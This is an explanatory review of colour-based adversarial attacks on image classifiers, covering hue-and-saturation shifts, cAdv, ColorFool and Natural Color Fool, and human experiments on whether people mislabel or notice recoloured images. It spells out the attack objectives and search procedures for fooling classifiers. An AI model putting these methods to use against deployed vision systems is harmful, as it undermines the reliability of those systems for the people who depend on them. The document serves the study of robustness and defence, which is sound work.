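# Do colour perturbations that fool machine vision also fool human observers?

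## Colour perturbations and what it means for a person to be fooled

A colour perturbation changes mainly the hue and saturation of an image and leaves the shapes in place. Some colour perturbations cause an image classifier, a program that names the main object in a photograph, to give the wrong answer. In one example from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019), a recolouring attack called cAdv turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the picture "tench", a freshwater fish, although a car was still plainly visible on the road. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, meaning an input deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake on it. The question here is whether such pictures also fool people.

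Nobody would take the car on the blue road for a fish, but that doesn't settle whether colour perturbations fool people. "Fooled" has more than one meaning, and most experiments with human viewers have used perturbations that change both colour and brightness.

### How an attacker changes a classifier's answer

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through many layers of arithmetic to produce one score per class. Models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities are positive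 and add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. This calculation treats colour and shape alike, so if fish in the training photographs tend to appear with blue water, blue pixels become evidence for fish.

Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its answers fit the labels. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture. The tool is the gradient, which gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers, the direction in which a small change would increase the model's loss (a measure of how little probability the model puts on the correct label). The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks in the review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, moves every number by the same small amount in that direction:

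x* = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, L the loss and x* the altered picture. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, and after each step they pull back any number that has strayed too far from its starting value. All of them look for an x* that meets two conditions:

d(x, x*) ≤ ε and ŷ(x*) ≠ ŷ(x)

The symbol ŷ stands for the model's answer and d for a measure of distance, usually the largest change to any single number. Epsilon (ε) is then the most that any red, green or blue value may change. With ε = 8, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Many papers write the same limit as 8/255.

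An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer beforehand, such as "tench", and searches for a picture that the model labels that way. When people view the pictures, an untargeted attack only lets an experimenter count their mistakes, while a targeted attack lets the experimenter predict which mistake they should make if they share the model's weakness.

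Attacks with a fixed ε are bounded. Recolouring attacks are mostly unrestricted, meaning that they don't cap changes to pixel values and the attacker keeps the picture sensible in some other way. Changing a grey pixel at (128, 128, 128) to a mid-blue (60, 100, 200) moves its values by up to 72, far outside the bounds that researchers normally use. A bound on pixel values also does not distinguish colour from brightness. Adding 8 to all three values lightens a pixel, and adding 8 to red while taking 8 from green tints it, but both changes have the same size under the bound. Ordinary bounded attacks change colour and brightness together, so a person's mistake on one of their images is weak evidence about the effect of colour.

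An attacker can compute gradients only for a model whose internals are visible. To attack any other system, the attacker makes the image using an available model and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also affects the other system. Transfer between networks is common but patchy. The cAdv images that Bhattad and colleagues made with one network fooled that network 99.8% of the time and two others 29% and 31% of the time. Images from three earlier attacks on the same network transferred at most 17% of the time. Experimenters can't compute gradients for a human brain either, so they also depend on transfer when they try to fool people with machine-made images.

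The main defence is adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images at each step and the network learns to label the altered versions correctly. This gives partial protection. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) labelled 93.7% of clean images correctly and 73.7% of images attacked at ε = 8. On ImageNet, the four adversarially trained networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) kept between 42% and 62% accuracy at ε = 4. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that perturbations made with adversarially trained networks transfer to people far better than those made with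 ordinary networks.

### Luminance, chrominance and two colour spaces

The human eye has three types of cone cell, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. Early stages of the visual system combine the cones' signals into a light-dark signal and two colour signals, one running roughly from red to green and the other from blue to yellow. Luminance is the light-dark part of an image, and chrominance is the part that carries only colour. Two patches that differ in colour but have the same luminance are isoluminant.

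People see less spatial detail in chrominance than in luminance. Fine red and green stripes blur together at a width where black and white stripes are still distinct. Television engineers were exploiting this by 1950, and Ho and Wookey (2020) note in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* that video formats still store colour at lower resolution than brightness. In their example pictures, an apple is still easy to recognise when its colour is removed or badly distorted, but harder to recognise when the colour is kept and the brightness is levelled out. This is a single example, but it fits the general expectation that people rely on luminance to see shape.

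The eye is poor at seeing fine detail in chrominance, but a broad patch of wrong colour is conspicuous. Ho and Wookey hoped to hide an attack in the colour channels of CIFAR-10 images. When they removed the brightness part of the perturbation, the attack generally stopped working on their small network. A cruder version, which pushed the red, green and blue values of a pixel in opposite directions, left a coloured speckle more visible than the ordinary attack. They judged the visibility themselves. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, so once enlarged, each speck may have been big enough for the eye to resolve its colour.

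HSV, a colour space that recurs in these experiments, describes a pixel by hue (an angle on the colour wheel), saturation (how far the colour is from grey) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). It is easy to compute, and an attacker can change hue and saturation while holding value fixed. Value is a poor measure of luminance, though. Pure yellow (255, 255, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 255) both have a value of 255. Video engineers approximate brightness as 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B, which gives about 226 for the yellow and 29 for the blue. Changing only the hue in HSV can therefore make a bright object dark, and someone who then misidentifies it may be reacting to the loss of brightness.

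CIELAB has one axis for lightness, L, and two for colour: a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. Its designers spaced the colours so that the distance between any two roughly matches how different they look. The cAdv attack works in this space. A colourisation network receives the photograph's L channel and fills in a and b, while the attacker steers its choice of colours. The outlines of the car remain visible because most of them are in the L channel.

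Outlines that survive a colour change should help people more than classifiers, because people have a strong shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape when it conflicts with texture or colour. Wichmann and Geirhos, in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), review an experiment with composite pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People answered almost exclusively by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet went by texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on their design. Later networks narrowed the gap without closing it. The experiment set shape against texture, of which colour was only one part, so it supports the prediction about recoloured objects but does not test it.

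### Three senses of "fooled"

An altered picture can fool a person in three ways. In a label error, the observer names the wrong object. In directional bias, the observer's choices lean toward the class the attack targeted, even if the observer still recognises the object. In an unnoticed change, the observer cannot tell that the image was altered.

An experiment on one of these senses of being fooled provides little evidence about the other two. Suppose an attacker recolours a photograph of a banana bright blue, and a classifier now labels it "shark". Viewers notice the colour at once and still call the object a banana, so they have neither mislabelled it nor missed the change. Now suppose the experimenter offers only "shark" and "lion" as answers. If most viewers pick "shark", their choices show directional bias, even though none of them saw a shark. They may simply have reasoned that blue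 goes with the sea. If the tint were much fainter, nobody would notice it, and everybody would say "banana".

Each sense of being fooled also needs its own comparison. Label errors count only above the rate at which the same viewers mislabel the unaltered pictures, which can be high when pictures are shown only briefly. Measuring directional bias requires a targeted attack and a chance level. Whether viewers notice a change depends heavily on what they know beforehand. In the survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people first saw a clean image and a heavily perturbed one, then judged whether each of 50 images had been perturbed. The images were either unperturbed or perturbed at ε = 1, 2, 4 or 8. Viewers prepared this way will presumably notice more changes than viewers who expect an ordinary photograph.

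It also matters whether viewers can compare the picture with its original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish between a perturbed image that nobody could tell from the starting image and an input that merely looks like a real one. They add a looser category, the content-preserving change, which may be as visible as the attacker likes. In their example, someone pirating a broadcast of a boxing match crops the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter, and the audience sees the cropping but does not mind. The blue banana is content-preserving in this sense.

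### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Some definitions of "adversarial example" exclude pictures that fool people. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires the altered input to stay in its original class, and it interprets the true class as the one a human would choose. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for unrestricted adversarial examples. Most people must still give the picture the same label, the model must give a different one, and people's average rating of how modified the picture looks must be within 0.2 of their rating for real pictures, on a scale from −2 to +2. A picture that misled most people about the object, or that looked clearly altered to them, would therefore not count as an adversarial example. The volunteers in that study rated how modified the pictures looked but did not name the objects, so the study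 did not test the first condition.

Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", says in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that it has no standard definition. He prefers to define it by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake, and to measure mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people also have illusions. *SoK* (2024), a paper on what attackers know about their targets, also bases its definition on an incorrect answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, needed such a definition to run their experiment. They point out that if an adversarial example had to be invisible, or had to differ from human judgment, nobody could make one for humans. They count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, so they can score a network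 and a person by the same rule.

Elsayed and colleagues state that the rule assumes the perturbation is too small to change what the picture truly shows. They could support this assumption by pointing out that viewers without a time limit generally still named the original object. They concede that researchers would need a better source of truth than human labelling for an attack meant to fool those viewers too.

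Bartoldson and colleagues ran into this difficulty. Three members of their team tried to label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network had misclassified. The average human score on the full test set came to about 90%, assuming that people would label all the remaining images correctly. The paper classes 727 of the images as "invalid" because they no longer fit their original labels, and recommends removing them from the benchmark. Yet one caption describes the same kind of image as an attack that transfers to humans. Both descriptions fit the responses, and the choice between them depends on whether the original label still applies to the altered image.

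Wichmann and Geirhos have a different complaint. They accept the machine definition for people, but only if it is applied in full, so that a tiny change can make any starting image look like any target class. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation of at most 1% per pixel value (about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale) will make people see a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. They don't accept the 2018 experiment as proof of human adversarial examples, because it used related pairs such as cat and dog, and showed images so briefly that people were right about the originals only about 75% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues have since come closer to meeting the full definition. With nine animal categories and 200 milliseconds of viewing, people chose the attacker's target 60% of the time. But the perturbations were several times larger than the conjecture allows and were not confined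 to colour.

A strict limit on perturbation size works badly for colour, because recolouring can shift pixel values by a quarter of their range without moving any outline. Elsayed and colleagues' rule works better, at least for objects such as cars and bananas, whose clean label still clearly applies after recolouring. It is less reliable where colour helps to define the class. If an attacker turns a lemon green and a viewer says "lime", the answer counts as a label error under the rule, but one could as fairly say that the attacker has made a picture of a lime. Experimenters can avoid the problem by using objects that come in any colour, or by reporting results for objects like lemons separately.

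## Shifting the hue and saturation of a whole image

The simplest way to recolour a photograph is to rotate every colour by the same angle on the colour wheel. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) found in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* that doing this and changing the saturation made a good classifier mislabel almost every image. Fazlija and colleagues call this method the first unrestricted attack based on colour. Hosseini and Poovendran also claimed that people still recognise the objects in the altered images, but they ran no experiment to check.

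### The 2018 attack

They began with a general problem. Given a picture x, find a picture x* such that

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

where F is the classifier's answer and Ω is the answer of the human visual system. Nobody can compute Ω, so they replaced it with a condition on pixels. People name things by shape more than by colour, they reasoned, and in HSV the value channel carries the structure of the object. An attacker who leaves value alone should therefore leave the object recognisable.

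Changing hue and saturation separately for each pixel would cover the picture in coloured noise. To avoid this, they added one number, δ_H, to the hue of every pixel and one number, δ_S, to every saturation. With all three channels on a scale from 0 to 1, the problem becomes:

minimise |δ_S| subject to

- x*_H = (x_H + δ_H) mod 1
- x*_S = clip(x_S + δ_S, 0, 1)
- x*_V = x_V
- F(x*) ≠ F(x)

Hue is circular, so "mod 1" wraps a hue of 1.1 round to 0.1. Saturation has a minimum and a maximum, so "clip" keeps it within that range. The attack keeps δ_S small because very grey or very garish pictures look unnatural. It does not penalise hue shifts, even a half-turn of the colour wheel.

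This attack adjusts only two numbers, a hue shift δ_H and a saturation shift δ_S, whereas an ordinary attack on a CIFAR-10 image can adjust 3,072. It finds them by random search. On trial i of N, counting from zero, the algorithm draws δ_H at random from the whole hue circle and δ_S at random between −i/N and i/N. It applies both shifts to the image, runs the classifier and stops at the first misclassification. With N = 1,000, the first trial changes only the hue, trial 100 can move saturation by up to 0.1, and the last trials can turn the image almost grey. The widening range favours small saturation shifts but doesn't guarantee the smallest one.

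Hosseini and Poovendran tried the attack on three networks, two of them versions of VGG16, a standard design of the time.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on original and colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first random hue shift fooled the ordinary VGG16 on more than 14% of images. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection, which is unsurprising because a hue shift can change pixel values a lot. Training on randomly colour-shifted images helped much more, though the search still lowered that network's accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

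A targeted version of the attack worked 35.4% of the time, so on average it could reach about three of the nine wrong classes for each picture. This limits tests of whether the same changes bias people toward a particular class, because the experimenter could use only the pairs of picture and target class for which some shift in hue and saturation fools the model.

### The claim that people recognise the objects

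Hosseini and Poovendran support the claim with shape bias, citing a 1988 study of early word learning, and with their own sample pictures, in which they judge every object recognisable. Word-learning tasks test which feature of an object people attach a new name to, and the object's shape is easy to see. A CIFAR-10 photograph is only 32 pixels wide, and a viewer who can barely make out a frog's outline may depend more on its green colour than they would in a sharp picture.

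The sample pictures are better evidence, because anyone can check them. But the authors knew what each picture showed, and a few examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate. A proper test would show one group of new viewers only the colour-shifted images and another group only the originals, then count each group's labelling errors. Experiments on how people recognise falsely coloured objects come closer to this, though their pictures weren't chosen to fool a classifier.

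The choice of CIFAR-10 does help the claim, because none of its ten classes is defined by colour. A blue frog is still a frog. A colour shift is more likely to change the correct label in ImageNet, which has separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes as well as a class for lemons.

Hosseini and Poovendran also describe the altered pictures as natural-looking, which is a claim about whether people notice the change. But when Fazlija and colleagues had volunteers rate pictures from this attack, the volunteers on average thought the pictures had probably been modified.

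### Constant value does not mean constant luminance

The attack's substitute for human vision is the condition x*_V = x_V, which is weaker than it looks because value is a poor measure of luminance. Relative luminance, a more exact measure than the video engineers' formula, weights the light from each primary colour by the eye's sensitivity:

Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

On standard computer displays, luminance is 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B, where R, G and B are light intensities from 0 to 1. These intensities differ from stored pixel values except at the two ends of the scale. Pure yellow has R = G = 1 and B = 0, so its luminance is about 0.93. A half-turn in hue makes it pure blue, which has a luminance of about 0.07, roughly a thirteenth of yellow's.

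| Hue angle | Colour | Value | Relative luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | red | 1 | 0.21 |
| 60° | yellow | 1 | 0.93 |
| 120° | green | 1 | 0.72 |
| 180° | cyan | 1 | 0.79 |
| 240° | blue | 1 | 0.07 |
| 300° | magenta | 1 | 0.28 |

Photographs seldom contain colours this pure, but duller colours show the same effect. A half-turn in hue changes a straw yellow with pixel values (200, 180, 80) to (80, 100, 200), and its luminance drops from about 0.46 to 0.15. Saturation shifts can also change luminance. Removing all saturation from pure blue while holding value at 1 produces white.

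Shifting an image's hue can alter the light-dark structure that people use to see shape. Imagine a pure yellow toy on a mid-grey table with a luminance of about 0.22. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees turns the toy blue but leaves the table unchanged, because hue has no effect on grey. The toy was lighter than the table and is now darker, so its outline stays in the same place but the contrast reverses, as in a photographic negative. Hosseini and Poovendran say that people find negatives harder to recognise than colour-shifted images, but some of their colour-shifted images may be partly negatives.

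Part of VGG16's fall to 5.7% may also come from the change in luminance rather than colour. An attacker could avoid most of that change by rotating the two colour axes of CIELAB and leaving lightness alone. However, no display can show a vivid blue as light as a vivid yellow, so the colours would have to become paler, which would limit the attack.

### Newer networks under hue rotation

Most later measurements of hue rotation don't search for a damaging angle. They rotate each picture by a random or preset amount and report the average accuracy, which can hide a great deal. Suppose ten pictures each fool a network at exactly one of ten angles, a different angle for each picture. The network then scores 90% at every angle and 90% on average. An attacker who may choose the angle separately for each picture brings it down to zero. In symbols, with R_θ for rotation by the angle θ and a score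 of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- average accuracy = mean over pictures and angles of score(R_θ x)
- worst-case accuracy = mean over pictures of the minimum over θ of score(R_θ x)

One random hue shift fooled VGG16 on about one picture in seven. A search of up to 1,000 shifts that could also change saturation fooled it on about 94% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) describes a later, more efficient method than random guessing, which adjusts the hue angle by gradient descent when the attacker has access to the network's internals.

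In the broadest measurement of random shifts, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each image received one hue shift drawn evenly from the whole circle, and the study counted how many of each network's originally correct answers became wrong. ResNet50, an older standard network, lost 14.6% of them, close to VGG16's first-trial figure on CIFAR-10. The most resistant network was the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels on 142 million curated images. It lost 2.1%, and the smallest version lost 7.0%. The least resistant, ViT-MAE, lost 33.6%, though it was also right about only 52.3% of the unaltered images. Random changes in saturation did much less damage, and no network lost more than 8.3%.

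The best recent networks are therefore hard to fool with a random hue. These figures don't show how the networks would perform against a hue chosen by search, and there are no human results to compare them with. Zimmerli and colleagues tested six people, but on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It used 493 pictures with questions whose answers don't depend on colour. Each picture also had nine recoloured versions, made by shifting the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole picture, in the part the question was about, or in the largest unrelated part. InternVL2.5-78B answered correctly on the original and all nine versions for 86.2% of pictures, and GPT-4o did so for 46.2%.

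This score lies between an average and a true worst case, and any unreliability lowers it. A model that was right 95% of the time, with random errors, would get all ten versions right only 60% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's failures were probably random errors, since prompting it to reason step by step raised its score to 69.9%. Liang and colleagues measured human accuracy on most of their other tasks but not on this one.

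Fazlija and colleagues ran the 2018 attack's search on a newer network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The attack succeeded on 14.2% of them, compared with about 90% for the earlier adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. But the photographs were presumably harder to attack than typical ones, because the researchers had chosen those that showed a single ImageNet object and that the network classified correctly with the highest confidence.

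### Shape bias without colour invariance

A comparison from September 2026 supports that suspicion, and also bears on the argument about people. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained nine versions of one network, ResNet-34, in different ways and rotated the hue of the ImageNet validation images in steps of 36°. They also measured accuracy on greyscale images and shape bias, scored from 0 (all decisions by texture) to 1 (all by shape). Five of the nine versions show the pattern:

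| Training | Unaltered images | Mean over ten hue angles, including 0° | Greyscale | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% | 0.21 |
| With random noise | 74.4% | 62.6% | 63.3% | 0.26 |
| With restyled images | 72.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 0.43 |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 50.6% | 49.5% | 0.57 |
| With an event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 |

The greyscale column helps with the luminance problem, because greyscale images lose their colour but keep their pattern of light and dark. The ordinary network lost more than 11 points on them, so it does depend on colour itself. On average it did only slightly worse with wrong colours than with none, although its accuracy dropped sharply at some angles. A network trained with a longer, more modern recipe still fell from 75.9% on unaltered images to an average of 64.0% on hue-rotated ones.

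The adversarially trained network did worst of the nine under rotation. Averaged over only the rotated images, its accuracy fell by about a quarter, even though nobody had selected the angles to fool it. Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training discourages a network from using fine texture and so makes it rely more on colour. Surprisingly, a deliberate search fooled Fazlija's similar network on only 14.2% of photographs. The most likely explanation is the selection of easy photographs, though the two networks also differed in size and training.

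The network that held up best in the table learned partly from a teacher network trained on recordings from an event camera, which captures changes in brightness but no colour. In a further test, a teacher trained on black-and-white edge drawings gave about the same protection, with a mean of 66.1% over the ten angles. Both results suggest that a network can learn to rely on outlines that survive recolouring.

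A high shape bias did not provide this protection by itself. The adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias of the nine but the lowest resistance to hue rotation. Training on restyled images, which replace an object's texture with that of a painting, doubled the ordinary network's shape bias but barely changed its accuracy under rotation. Hosseini and Poovendran argue that people can recognise objects in any colour because they have a shape bias, but that inference fails for these networks. It may well hold for people, whose shape bias is far stronger (0.96 on the same scale), but that score does not measure how well they recognise objects in unusual colours, such as a blue frog.

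## Recolouring parts of a photograph and asking people whether it looks real

Shifting the hue of a whole photograph recolours the skin and grass in it, so people spot the change easily. Later attacks try to put new colours only where people will accept them, such as on an umbrella, which can be almost any colour, but not on a road, which is nearly always grey. Two groups of researchers have tested the best known of these attacks, cAdv, by asking people whether its pictures look real, and their results seem to conflict. Viewers in one study could barely tell cAdv's pictures from untouched photographs, while viewers in the other rated the pictures close to "definitely modified".

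### How cAdv chooses its colours

The colourisation network in cAdv can colour the same photograph in many natural-looking ways, and Bhattad and colleagues search among these for one that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. The network takes three inputs:

- the photograph's lightness channel in CIELAB, which the attack never changes
- hints, which give the two colour values, a and b, for a small number of pixels
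- a mask, which marks where those pixels are

From these the network fills in a and b for the whole picture. It has learned from real photographs, so its colours vary smoothly and usually stop at the edges of objects. The attack adjusts the hints and the mask to minimise

J(F(C(L, hints, mask)), t)

Here C is the colourisation network, F is the classifier, t is the target class, and J is a loss that falls as the classifier's probability for t rises. In each round, the attack computes the gradient of J through both networks, adjusts the hints and mask slightly, and recolours the picture. It stops when the classifier labels the picture as t and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 between rounds.

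So far, nothing prevents the attack from turning a road blue. cAdv therefore begins by estimating which colours in the photograph are predictable. It sorts the pixels into eight clusters of similar colour. For each pixel, the colourisation network gives a probability p to every possible colour, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how unsure the network is:

H = −Σ p ln p

If the network gives a road pixel a 90% chance of being grey and a 10% chance of being brown, H is about 0.33. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten colours for an umbrella pixel, H is about 2.30. The attack averages H over each cluster and takes its starting hints, usually 50, from the original colours of the k clusters with the lowest averages. The hints hold the road only loosely to grey, because the attack can adjust them later. A larger k keeps more of the picture close to its original colours. With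 500 hints, the attack often produced unrealistic colours, because it had difficulty matching them while also fooling the classifier.

This search is far more flexible than Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shift. In the same researchers' tests on ImageNet photographs, cAdv produced the chosen wrong class almost every time, while the hue shift did so only 1.2% of the time.

### Colours that suggest another class

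Bhattad and colleagues also tried a cruder version of cAdv that retrains the colourisation network for each picture and uses no hints. This removes the protection for predictable colours, and the results look unrealistic. The "tench" picture of a car on a blue road came from this version. When the target was "golf cart", the attack spread a green tint over the picture, probably because photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass. The attack was not given a list of which colours go with which class. It found them by following the classifier's gradients, so the classifier must use those colours as evidence for the class.

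The link between colour and target was weaker in the version with hints, so class colours can't fully explain that version's success. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that isoluminant blobs of colour, which they noticed in the altered pictures, may also contribute. In natural photographs, colour usually changes at the edge of an object, where luminance tends to change too. They argue that classifiers trained on ImageNet have therefore probably had no isoluminant colours to learn from, and that cAdv may work by introducing them.

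This is plausible but untested. cAdv keeps lightness fixed, so any patch of colour it adds to an evenly lit wall will be isoluminant, even if the classifier is responding only to the colour. "Never" is also too strong, because printed fabric and painted signs contain some colour boundaries with little difference in luminance. A better test would add the same patches with and without a matching change in luminance, and compare how often the classifier fails.

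### ColorFool, Natural Color Fool and colour filters

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) also keeps CIELAB lightness fixed, but it uses a second network to divide the photograph into labelled regions, which have different rules for which colours are allowed. The attack leaves people untouched, keeps plants within greens and yellows, and keeps sky and water within greens and blues. Everything else can take any colour. The attack tries random colour shifts, small ones first, until the classifier fails. If the second network misses part of a person's arm, that part may turn purple.

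Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, borrow colours from real photographs. Their attack, NCF, has a library of 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region, such as mountain or car. It picks a distribution for every region in the picture and blends them in proportion to area. It then recolours the picture to match the blend:

x' = T(x − μ) + μ'

Here x is a pixel's three CIELAB values, μ is the picture's average colour, μ' is the average colour of the blend, and T is a table of nine numbers. NCF tries 50 random blends, keeps the one that misleads the classifier most, and fine-tunes T using gradients. It repeats this ten times and keeps the best result.

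T acts on all three channels, so NCF can change lightness as well as colour. The same T applies to the whole picture, so the sky may not get the colours chosen for sky. The blend can therefore be realistic overall while individual objects get colours they never have in real life.

Colour filters are closer to ordinary photo editing. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) uses the tone curves found in programs such as Photoshop. One curve turns each red value into a new one, and two more do the same for green and blue. The attack divides each curve into pieces, usually 64, and uses gradients to adjust how steeply each piece rises. With four pieces, making the first twice as steep as the others would raise a value of 0.25 to 0.40 on a scale of 0 to 1. These curves can also change brightness.

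Zhao and colleagues also made a version that imitates popular Instagram filters. The plain filters lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% for one style and 87.8% for another. Adversarial pictures in the same styles lowered it below 9%. An ordinary-looking filter can therefore hide an attack, at least from viewers who expect filtered photographs.

### How much of the effect comes from colour

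If a classifier still makes extra mistakes on a greyscale version of an altered picture, those mistakes probably come from changes in luminance. Yuan and colleagues tested greyscale conversion as one of several defences. They made the altered pictures with one network, Inception-v3, and tested them on another, VGG-19.

| Attack | Errors on colour pictures | Errors after conversion to grey |
|---|---|---|
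| None | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| cAdv | 23.4% | 27.8% |
| Colour filter (early version) | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| ColorFool | 31.8% | 31.1% |
| Hue shift | 45.8% | 33.6% |
| NCF | 57.7% | 37.9% |

Converting the pictures to grey removed almost all of cAdv's effect. The classifier made only about one percentage point more errors on the grey cAdv pictures than on grey versions of the untouched photographs. The difference was 11 points for NCF and 7 for the hue shift. ColorFool should have left no difference, but it rounds and clips colours that a screen can't show, which may change their lightness.

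Of these attacks, cAdv therefore comes closest to changing only colour, and people's reactions to its pictures are the best evidence about colour. Reactions to NCF's pictures may partly reflect changes in light and shade. But the test covers only pictures made to fool one network and then tested on another, and attacks made directly against a more resistant network could behave differently.

### Pairs of pictures shown for three seconds

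Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv's pictures on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In each trial, a worker saw one altered and one unaltered picture for three seconds, then had up to five minutes to say which was realistic. For each attack, the researchers used 200 altered pictures in 600 pairs, and at least ten workers judged every pair. In total, 598 workers took part. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under 30 seconds.

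An attack's score is the share of trials in which workers chose the altered picture as the realistic one. A score of 0.5 means they could not tell the two apart.

| Version of cAdv | Score | Success after JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.427 | 52.3% |
| k = 2 | 0.437 | 46.6% |
| k = 4 | 0.473 | 42.6% |
| k = 8 | 0.476 | 38.2% |

The last column shows how often the attack still fooled the classifier after ordinary image compression. Protecting more of the original colours made the pictures more convincing but the attack more fragile.

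If workers spot the altered picture in a fraction d of trials and guess in the rest, the score is (1 − d)/2, so d = 1 − 2 × score. By this estimate, workers spotted the alteration in about 15% of trials for k = 1 and 5% for k = 8.

Bhattad and colleagues conclude that workers had a hard time telling the pictures apart. That is fair, but the scores suggest it wasn't impossible. With 6,000 independent judgements, chance alone would typically move a score by about 0.0065, and even the best version of cAdv fell below 0.5 by nearly four times that amount. The real uncertainty is larger, because each worker made many judgements and so they weren't fully independent.

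The test also wasn't very sensitive. For comparison, the researchers made a noisy attack that changed pixel values by up to about 88 on the 0 to 255 scale. Changes that large should be conspicuous, but workers still chose its pictures as realistic 33% of the time. Some of this insensitivity probably came from the subjects of the photographs. When the alteration was only faint noise, workers chose the altered picture 75% of the time if it showed a merganser (a kind of duck) and 27% if it showed a photocopier. Noise that faint can't explain such a difference, so most likely the two pictures in a pair usually showed different things and workers favoured some subjects over others. Such preferences pull an attack's overall score towards 0.5, because they can outweigh small signs of alteration.

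The comparison between attacks is more convincing, because they were all tested the same way. With k = 4, cAdv changed pixel values by up to about 114 and scored 0.473, while smaller but noisier changes scored 0.332. People seem to tolerate smooth colour changes much better than speckle.

Zhao and colleagues compared the recolouring attacks by showing workers an original photograph above two altered versions and asking which version would be more acceptable to share on social media. Ten reliable workers judged each of 222 photographs. Workers preferred cAdv to ColorFool 74% of the time and to the colour filter 68% of the time, and they preferred the filter to ColorFool 60% of the time. Both options were always altered, so the study ranks the attacks but doesn't show whether any of their pictures would pass as real.

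### SCOOTER's ratings of single pictures

Zhao and colleagues also point out that people normally see an altered picture without the original beside it. Fazlija and colleagues tested that situation with a procedure called SCOOTER. Each of their 346 participants rated pictures from one of six attacks. The hue shift had 74 participants, cAdv had 61 and NCF had 61. The other 150 rated pictures from three attacks that use image generators to redraw parts of a photograph.

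Participants came from Prolific, another site for paid online tasks, and had already declared that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. To reach the main task, they had to read five colour-vision plates without a mistake and find the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. The main task included six checks: three badly corrupted pictures and three with written instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more. For the hue shift, 128 people accepted the invitation and 74 gave usable answers.

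Each participant rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They had no time limit and took about six seconds per photograph. The photographs were chosen at random from a set of 2,966, so participants didn't necessarily see both versions of a scene.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered | Gap |
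|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.984 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.593 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.716 |

Participants were clearly suspicious of the altered pictures, but they rated even the real ones only "probably real" on average. Of the six attacks, a generator-based one that mostly sharpens edges and distorts backgrounds had the smallest gap between ratings of real and altered pictures, about 1.1. It fooled the classifier on only 8% of photographs.

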